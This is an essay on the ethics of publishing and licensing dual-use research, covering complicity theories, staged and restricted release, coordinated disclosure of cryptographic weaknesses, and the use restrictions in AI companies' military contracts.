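Three hypothetical people have worked on the tracking algorithm. The early author published the first version before anyone used such methods for policing. The improver knows that the ministry uses the algorithm to track a religious minority, and keeps publishing better versions for anyone to use. The adviser has a contract to fit the algorithm to the ministry's cameras.

| Test | Early author | Improver | Adviser |
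| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A free choice breaks the chain | Not responsible | Not responsible | Hard to apply, since adviser and officials act together |
| Foreseeable harm, and supplying the means (Uniacke) | Not responsible, if the use was unforeseeable | Responsible | Responsible |
| Double effect | No foreseen harm to justify | Allowed if the good is great enough and needs open release | Forbidden, if the contract is to find these people |
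| Participation (Kutz) | Not complicit | Probably not complicit, unless the ministry pays for or directs the work | Complicit |
| Knowing contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Not to blame, if the use was unforeseeable | Complicit, usually to a small degree | Seriously complicit, or a co-principal |
| Total consequences (Glover) | Depends on what could be expected then | Depends on who else would publish | Depends on who else would advise |

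With invented numbers, the formula gives each of the three a different amount of blame. Suppose BF is 0.8 for all of them. The early author could not have known, so RF and the blame are both zero. The improver acts knowingly, so RF is 1, but contributes only 0.1 and does not share the ministry's purpose. The improver's blame is therefore 0.08. If the adviser's contribution is 0.5 and shared purpose is 0.3, the blame is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. If the ministry had forced the adviser to help by threatening to kill a relative, RF and the blame would both be zero, even though the contribution would be the same.

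The theories mostly agree that an early author who didn't know about the harmful use is not to blame, but only if the ignorance was reasonable. Redmon and Farhadi, for example, could not have pleaded ignorance, because they raised the danger in their own paper. Somebody who could have found the likely users in an afternoon, and didn't look, is in much the same position. Learning about the ministry later does not make an early author blameworthy for the first paper, but one who then carries on as before becomes an improver.

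The theories disagree about the improver. Under Kutz's principle, an improver who works alone and has no connection with the ministry is probably not responsible. That is hard to accept if the improver knows that the ministry installs every new version within a month. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, which discusses how to assign blame for collective wrongs such as genocide, Lawson (2013) also finds the principle attractive but too narrow. Under Uniacke's test and Lepora and Goodin's, the improver is responsible and has to justify each release, which is more plausible. The justification might succeed if hospitals benefit a great deal from the new versions and a restricted release could not reach the hospitals. It would fail for an improvement that mainly helps to pick faces out of a crowd.

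The distinction between intending and foreseeing harm is useful again in the adviser's case. If the improved system never found a single member of the minority, the researcher who improved it could still be satisfied with the research, but the adviser would have failed at the job, because the harm is part of what the ministry is paying for. Reagle classes consultants who install such a system for an oppressive regime as co-principals, like the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery.

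The adviser can still argue that a keener consultant would have taken the contract. A strict consequentialist has to take this argument seriously, and might even approve of taking the contract if the adviser could slow the project down or steer it away from the worst uses, as some people hope to do by staying in a company. Kutz rejects this defence. Lepora and Goodin could accept that it reduces the adviser's contribution, and that some good result made the work right overall, but they would still count helping the ministry as a wrong.

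## Choosing what to publish, when and to whom

A researcher who keeps publishing better tracking algorithms has to justify each release, and the justification depends partly on what the release contains and who receives it. Researchers have at least six options between publishing everything and keeping silent, and they can combine them.

| Option | What it costs good users | Whom it mostly stops |
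| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish everything | Nothing | Nobody |
| Leave out details | The work is harder to check and build on | People who can't fill the gaps themselves |
| Delay | The benefits arrive later | Anyone who would not find the result alone in the meantime |
| Staged release | The strongest version arrives last | Opportunists, while the stages last |
| Warn defenders first | A short wait | Attackers who need the weakness to stay open |
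| Controlled access | Paperwork, and exclusion for people without credentials | People who would fail the check |
| Refuse one recipient | Nothing, unless the recipient had good uses too | That recipient, if there is no other source |
| Withhold | All the benefits | Anyone who can't make or steal the discovery |

Most people in the right-hand column lack skill, money or connections. A powerful actor usually has all three, so a researcher worried about such an actor should ask whether an option would affect it at all.

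Full publication can still include precautions. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers publishing clearly risky work, such as methods for manipulating video, state its legitimate uses and point readers to remedies, such as programs that detect manipulated images. Neither step hinders legitimate users, but the remedies help only if somebody builds them and others use them.

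### Leaving out details

Authors who withhold part of their work usually withhold code, settings or trained weights, which can hinder harmless users more than harmful ones. If the tracking group publishes its paper without the code, a security ministry's engineers can write their own in a few weeks, but a hospital without engineers can't use the algorithm at all. Other scientists also find it harder to check whether the method works.

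Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

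The removal did double the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an amateur who can't repair a failed attempt. But much of hacking is ordinary programming and troubleshooting, so a model that is good at these will probably be fairly good at hacking too. Moonshot also made the weights public in November, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A state's hacking unit has the experts and data to train the missing knowledge back in, but a small company that wants to test its own defences may not.

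### Staged release and GPT-2

Staged release means publishing in steps, with time between them to observe misuse or prepare defences. The best-known example in AI is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI described how the model worked but at first released only the smallest of four versions, which had about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. It released the two intermediate versions in May and August and the full one in November. It also gave some universities early access to the larger versions to study misuse and detection.

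Outsiders used the time for research. Kreps and McCain, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, showed each of 500 people one of four articles about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Three came from a medium-sized GPT-2 and one from the *New York Times*. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for the real one. This suggested that even the weaker versions of GPT-2 could produce passable propaganda.

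When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That could mean the fears were exaggerated, the delay had worked, or nobody had noticed the misuse. A government propaganda office has good reason to hide its work, so a few months without reported misuse provide little evidence about what it is doing. Such an office could also have waited nine months for the full model, or trained its own from OpenAI's description, as the two Brown University students did in August, before OpenAI had finished its release.

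In 2020, OpenAI let customers use GPT-3, its next model, over the internet but did not publish the weights. This meant it could cut off a user after release, which it could not do with GPT-2.

The experiment did not produce a consensus. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, held meetings about publication over the following two years. Some researchers said the consequences of their work were not their responsibility. Others accepted responsibility but disagreed strongly about how to weigh open inquiry against possible harm.

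### Warning defenders first

Cryptographers can warn the people affected before they publish, as people who find software flaws usually do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that its designers hoped would resist future quantum computers. The trade newsletter qtonicquantum reported in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* that Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication. It had been open to examination since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, but it was only a candidate for a standard, so nobody had to replace a working system.

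Anthropic used a similar procedure in November for results about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to survive attack by quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. This allowed the cryptographers to publish the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. The group (CIRG) found that the main new attack needs a large quantum computer. Against the current US standards, the attack would also take far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 operations (a number with 302 digits), which is vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical.

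The attack is important because it means that enlarging these systems in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but it isn't clear whether any improvement will make systems in use easier to break. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption and asked standards bodies to approve more alternatives based on different mathematics. Three days later, NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should switch to them faster.

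Some people were alarmed despite the two weeks' notice. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda complained that a purely theoretical result had received too much attention. But anyone worried could read the papers and an assessment by experts outside the company.

This approach works best when the defenders are few, easy to identify and able to act. For the tracking algorithm, the nearest equivalents are privacy regulators, courts and groups that represent the people likely to be tracked. They can challenge a purchase or a law, but a head start of two weeks would hardly help them. They need evidence of what the system can do, and often money for lawyers.

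### Controlled access

Biologists recently used controlled access for a study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that these checks could not reliably detect harmful proteins redesigned with freely available AI software. Eric Horvitz, a co-author, describes on his page *The Paraphrase Project* how the team worked with four DNA companies to test and patch the screening software. The patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their function.

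Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some advisers urged full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the team's work, while others urged restraint. The team published the paper in *Science* but put sensitive data and methods into tiers. Researchers who want them must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, which decides on each application so that the team doesn't have to.

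The arrangement takes up legitimate researchers' time, probably more so at small or little-known institutions, where researchers may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. It should work fairly well against someone who has modest skills and must buy DNA from a company. It does much less against a state weapons programme, which could make its own DNA without screening and has scientists who could repeat the study with the same free software. The patches did not fully solve the problem of weaker attackers either. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, covers what such screening can't do.

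Controlled access can also give powerful organisations an advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, for defensive use. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the participants. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and also supported open-source security work. Mozilla used the model to help fix several serious flaws in Firefox, which protects everyone who uses the browser. These recipients are a good choice for a researcher who mainly fears criminals, but a researcher who fears what the largest technology companies might do with such a tool would be giving it to them.

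### Wiener's refusal

Researchers sometimes know which recipient they object to. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked during the Second World War on predicting the path of an aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government's wartime research committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

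Wiener wrote that scholars had traditionally given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that to provide it "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

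Wiener's refusal did little to keep the paper from missile engineers. He pointed out that it belonged to the government and that the company could ask the government for it. Historians usually identify it as his 1942 report on prediction and on separating signals from noise. That report came out as an ordinary book in 1949, so any engineer could then buy it. The methods had many peaceful uses, and inconveniencing one company would not have justified keeping them from everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build large numbers of guided missiles.

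Wiener was able to withhold his own help. A company that has a difficult mathematical paper may still want its author to explain it, correct mistakes and adapt it to a new problem, and it cannot get that help from a library. Refusing a particular recipient therefore works better for advice than for documents. By publishing his reasons, Wiener also gave other scientists an argument for refusing similar requests, though it is hard to say how many used it.

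### Announcing a danger without the method

A different set of discoveries became partly public on December 2, 2026, two days after the lattice papers appeared. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

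Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The new post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, and the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers.

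There is a good case for withholding the method, because the defence already exists but takes years to install, and defenders can use the delay to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing the method now would help criminals and foreign governments long before most organisations had switched. However, two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, so others will probably find them too. Withholding the method can give organisations more time to switch, but nobody knows how much.

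Keeping part of a discovery secret proved difficult. Officials did not name the affected systems, but on the day of their announcement Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new advice with the NSA's usual recommendations. He inferred from the differences that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used group of encryption methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The authorities have not confirmed this. If he is right, an expert worked out what officials had withheld in less than a day, and a foreign intelligence agency could have used the same comparison to learn where to look for the weakness.

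Ordinary users had to guess what the unpublished findings meant, and some of the speculation was dire. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline. The lattice results had caused less confusion, partly because independent experts were free to explain them. As Soghoian understands it, experts who knew about the unpublished findings were sworn to secrecy.

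### Secrecy shared with a government

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. At least three, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and the government's AI standards centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

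For several months, the NSA, one of the world's most capable codebreaking agencies, knew about weaknesses that most users of the affected systems did not. Soghoian asks whether the agency had already found them, but only people with access to classified information can answer that. The companies gave it a head start unless it already knew, in which case they added little to its capability. New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. A government can do the same to its own critics or to friendly countries.

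There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited the findings. It issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and VandeHei considers the cooperation smart and proactive. The companies had few obvious alternatives, since somebody had to organise the defence of government networks. Going to the NSA made sense for anyone who mainly feared theft by China or use by criminals, but for someone who mainly feared American surveillance, it would have given the agency a new means of carrying it out.

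A researcher in that position can try to avoid relying on one confidant by telling defenders in several countries, or a panel that includes people outside government. This makes it harder for any one agency to exploit a weakness quietly while everyone else waits. An agreed date for publishing at least the names of the affected systems would limit how long it could do so. But each extra person could also leak the weakness, and a foreign agency may be no more trustworthy than a domestic one. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether the government keeps a flaw secret. The existing American process for such decisions is tilted towards secrecy, in Soghoian's view, and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

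Publishing an idea against the wishes of everyone else who knows about it is also risky because of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can take a harmful action alone, it tends to happen because one of them mistakenly judges it good.

### The case for openness

Secrecy mostly stops weak actors, so it can leave strong ones further ahead. A state with its own experts or a private briefing learns about a danger before the journalists, small companies and citizens who may need protection from it. Full publication gives everyone the same information, although some can use it better than others.

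Openness also exposes mistakes. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust an encryption system because it has withstood rigorous scrutiny, not because nobody has reported an attack. For example, public scrutiny led to HAWK's removal before anyone depended on it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, also doubts that a few laboratories or countries can contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's health, but her view is also the traditional one among cryptographers.

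She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. So the administration's request for a pause conflicts with her position much more than the companies' decision to withhold their methods does.

Replication matters for defences as well as for attacks. If only approved researchers can see the data behind a patch, fewer people can discover that it fails. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Defenders can use such negative results to judge what they can rely on. The results also save attackers some wasted effort, but that harm is usually small compared with the benefit of knowing which systems to adopt.

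Wider access also reaches defenders the researcher would not have thought to invite. The team that studied DNA screening worked with four companies, but a screening gap matters to every company that sells DNA. A published warning can reach all of them, even if the sensitive data can't be published.

These arguments are strongest in cryptography, where people can learn from a published attack which system to abandon and can often switch to another. They are weaker for person-tracking, because the people being tracked can't switch to a different body or way of walking, so the offence-defence balance is likely to be worse.

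The tracking group could therefore publish its test results without publishing its algorithm. Suppose its new version works at night, which no existing product does. The group could run the algorithm on its own servers for a few hospitals and keep the code and the central idea private, at least until others were close to the same result. It would lose the free scrutiny that publication brings, so it should pay an independent team to test the system. It could then publish how often the algorithm confuses one person with another. Those error rates would help hospitals decide whether to trust it and might help a defence lawyer question a similar match made by the police.

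## Setting conditions on use through licences, pledges and contracts

If the tracking group runs its algorithm for a few hospitals, it can also make them promise to use it only on their own patients. This promise would be a use restriction, a term in a licence, pledge or contract that forbids named uses. A licence is a permission that an author attaches to a work, usually on the same terms for everyone who takes a copy. A contract is an agreement with a particular user. A pledge is an organisation's public promise about its own conduct, and normally nobody can sue if the organisation breaks it.

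A use restriction needs four things to work:

1. The wording has to be clear enough for both sides to agree which uses it covers.
2. Somebody has to be able to find out about a breach.
3. Somebody has to have the legal right, the money and the will to act on it.
4. The user has to be unable simply to override the restriction, for instance by changing the law or punishing the supplier.

The hospitals would meet these requirements fairly easily. It is clear who a hospital's patients are, the group's servers would record each search, and the group could switch off the service. A security ministry with its own copy of the code might not meet the last three.

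The programmer Douglas Crockford had trouble with the first requirement. He released some widely used software on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Crockford later said that IBM's lawyers had asked for an exemption, because they didn't expect IBM to do evil with it but couldn't speak for IBM's customers.

### Licences for open models and code

In 2018 researchers proposed more precise terms, now known as Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Two well-known models were released under such licences in 2022: BLOOM, a language model built by an international collaboration of researchers, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Anyone may download these models, but their licences list prohibited uses. Anyone who passes on a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

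McDuff and colleagues estimated in 2024 that by the end of 2023 about 40,000 collections of code or models had licences restricting how they could be used. This figure probably overstates how many developers chose such a licence, because people who adapt Stable Diffusion have to keep its restrictions whether or not they care about them.

There is no well-known case of a developer winning in court over a breach of these use clauses. Developers can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, and few researchers can afford a lawsuit. The law is also unsettled. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled, in a dispute over model-railway software, that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. That ruling helps developers who license code, but a model's weights are numbers produced by an automatic process, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers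 them. If it doesn't, the developer may have a claim only against people who accepted the licence as a contract.

Lists of banned uses also have gaps. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbids some law-enforcement uses, such as predicting who will commit a crime, but does not mention military use.

These licences still have some effect. A large company's lawyers will usually read a licence before the company builds a product on the model, and may reject a use that the licence forbids. But the same caution deters harmless users. Under the standard definition of open-source software, a licence may not exclude any field of activity, so RAIL licences do not qualify, and some companies and projects avoid RAIL software altogether.

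### Llama and two armies

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets people download. Six researchers had described it in a paper that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers intended ChatBIT to process intelligence and support operational decisions. They had trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and it was unclear whether the army had put it into service.

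Meta's policy clearly ruled out military and espionage uses, and Meta said the PLA had no authorisation. The other three requirements were not met. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper. Meta had little prospect of enforcing its terms against the PLA in a Chinese court, and an American judgment would not have made the PLA delete its copy.

Meta also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the PLA did have alternatives, because the Chinese company Alibaba had been releasing open models since 2023.

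A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. It later extended the permission to allied countries. Until then, the ban had probably restrained Lockheed Martin more than the PLA, because an American contractor, unlike a foreign army, has to worry about breaking a licence. This is a fair argument for lifting the ban, but developers who had shared improvements to Llama, trusting that no army could lawfully use them, had no say in the decision.

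### Google's list of excluded applications

Pledges depend even more on the organisation that makes them. In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

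The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary certifications. But Google said it would still work with armed forces on things like cybersecurity and training. The pledge also might not have covered a general-purpose language model that helps to choose targets, because injuring people is not the model's principal purpose.

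Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI in a world of growing competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. The new principles commit Google to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under the old list, an outsider could have shown that a weapons contract broke Google's pledge, but this is much harder under the new test because Google weighs the benefits and risks in private.

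Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that about 14 months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

### Anthropic's two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

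That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI contractors. His AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026).

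On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened the company with the supply-chain label or the Defense Production Act if it did not accept by 5 p.m. on February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Government lawyers later told the court in California that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

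In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider ban on March 26. Her order (Lin, 2026) did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching to another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

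In August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic and cancelled the designation, ruling that it was illegal retaliation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had also dropped its central claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it.

The court in Washington upheld the other designation in September. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since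 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The government's best argument is that an army needs to know before an operation that its tools will work. Suppose a commander is using software that picks out incoming drones and recommends which to shoot down first. If the supplier might later decide that this counts as autonomous warfare, the commander has to plan for losing the software. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the military an essential tool and then reserves control over lawful uses of it.

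Two of the judges in Washington also worried about the technology itself. At the hearing in May, one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If outsiders can't tell how a model will behave, the buyer has to trust the people who trained it. But this argument applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

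Anthropic made two arguments for its restrictions. The first, a technical one, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A supplier is well placed to know how reliable its model is, and an army has good reason to listen. But this argument supports a restriction only until the model is reliable enough.

The second argument was that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which would amount to mass surveillance. The law has even larger gaps on weapons. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* points out that only a few US statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and that none of them concerns AI. A promise to stay within the law therefore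 rules out very little.

Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This weakens the complaint about a veto, because announcing two exclusions before signing a contract and helping a dissatisfied customer leave are quite different from interrupting an operation.

The reliability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which both sides agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Even if Anthropic wins, other suppliers have already seen what can happen to a company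 that refuses.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It has published only parts of the contract. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if the law or the Pentagon's policy requires a human to be in control. The Pentagon could narrow this restriction by changing its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, which would prevent this, but Tillipman notes that nobody can assess the claim without the full text.

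After a public backlash, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2 stating that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman sees a problem with the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks the system to search foreign messages and it also produces profiles of the Americans in them, the Pentagon could call the surveillance incidental. OpenAI also says that Pentagon intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

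Google has not published its contract, so the terms are known only from press reports. Nolan reports that under the contract Gemini "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thinks Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use.

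| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Intentional surveillance prohibited, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
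| Detecting a breach | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | OpenAI says it can check through its own monitoring software | Not public |
| Technical safeguards | Cannot enforce the two prohibitions | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

Anthropic had the clearest wording of the three, but no technical means of enforcing it. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but says it kept more control over the technology. It provides its models only through the cloud and not on devices such as drones, runs its own filters, and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI argues that this protects better than a usage policy alone. It has a point, since a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a lawsuit comes months later. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier who disagrees with the government usually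 has to keep working and claim money afterwards.

But OpenAI's filters may conflict with its contract, which promises use for "all lawful purposes". If a filter blocks something lawful, it is unclear which takes priority. Hegseth's strategy favours models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he hoped the government would tolerate the filters because the models were good, but that he expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the government wanted. The filters are a weaker safeguard than limits the government has agreed to obey, because they depend on its continued tolerance.

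According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated these safeguards quickly, in private and without congressional oversight. The public can't tell how restrictive they are.

### Turner's standards and review body

Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) proposes stronger terms. Alex Turner wrote it for Google while he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google signed the Pentagon contract without adopting the framework, and Turner later left over the contract. The published version would suit any company that sells AI and cloud computing to governments.

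Turner proposes two standards. The first is that the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable person must make an independent judgement about the target and the risk to civilians. Approving recommendations too quickly to evaluate them does not count. The standard does not restrict logistics or defences against incoming missiles.

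The second standard forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who are not already under investigation for specific reasons. It covers data the government buys as well as data it collects, so the government could not avoid the rule by using data brokers. Analysing data on an individual American, or on anyone on US soil, would require a judge's approval. The rules for people elsewhere are looser, and in war zones the military could use AI to identify previously unknown people. Turner concedes that this difference reflects political and legal realities, and that the moral case for protection does not depend on nationality.

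The design would also require any use close to either standard to run where the company could monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. For networks with no outside connection, the company would supply only models for narrow tasks such as translation, with other abilities removed as far as possible and licences that expire after a year. A customer that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show the company its legal reasoning, and a neutral third party would check compliance.

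A review body of seven senior staff would assess contracts:

- At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that sell to or work with the public sector, and one from another field, such as the law of war.
- The body would normally have ten working days to review a sensitive contract, and could take another ten.
- It could find that a contract broke a standard, but the chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead after giving written reasons.
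- An annual report to the company's AI staff would state how many times leaders had overridden a finding.
- If six of the seven members maintained a finding, it would go to a committee of the company's board. Five would be enough for a finding about weapons.
- Leaders who wanted to abolish the body would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings.

The last rule would have made Google's removal of its 2018 list more awkward, though not impossible. Staff could also ask whether their own project complied. If leaders overrode a finding that it did not, the company could not make those staff keep working on it.

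The wording is much more precise than the terms OpenAI and Google accepted, and the monitoring would give the company a real chance to notice a breach. Enforcement is the weak point, because the same leaders who want a contract can overrule the body. Turner relies on embarrassment, but only employees would see the report. The body's deliberations would be legally privileged, so the company could show them to a court when they helped its defence and withhold them from a victim who sued. Turner made these concessions to get the proposal accepted, and included some minor provisions so that opponents could negotiate them away.

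The proposal also gives the company the power to suspend the system, which is the power the Pentagon most wants to deny suppliers. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. A company could offer Turner's terms only if it was ready to lose the contract. Turner partly answers the objection by allowing leaders to limit particular functions instead when a full suspension would endanger people.

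### Which users a restriction can bind

Licences and contracts work best against companies, hospitals and universities in countries with independent courts, because these users have money and a reputation to lose. They do little against criminals or foreign armies. To keep the work from those users, the author has to hold it on a server and refuse them access, because they can ignore any terms attached to a downloadable copy.

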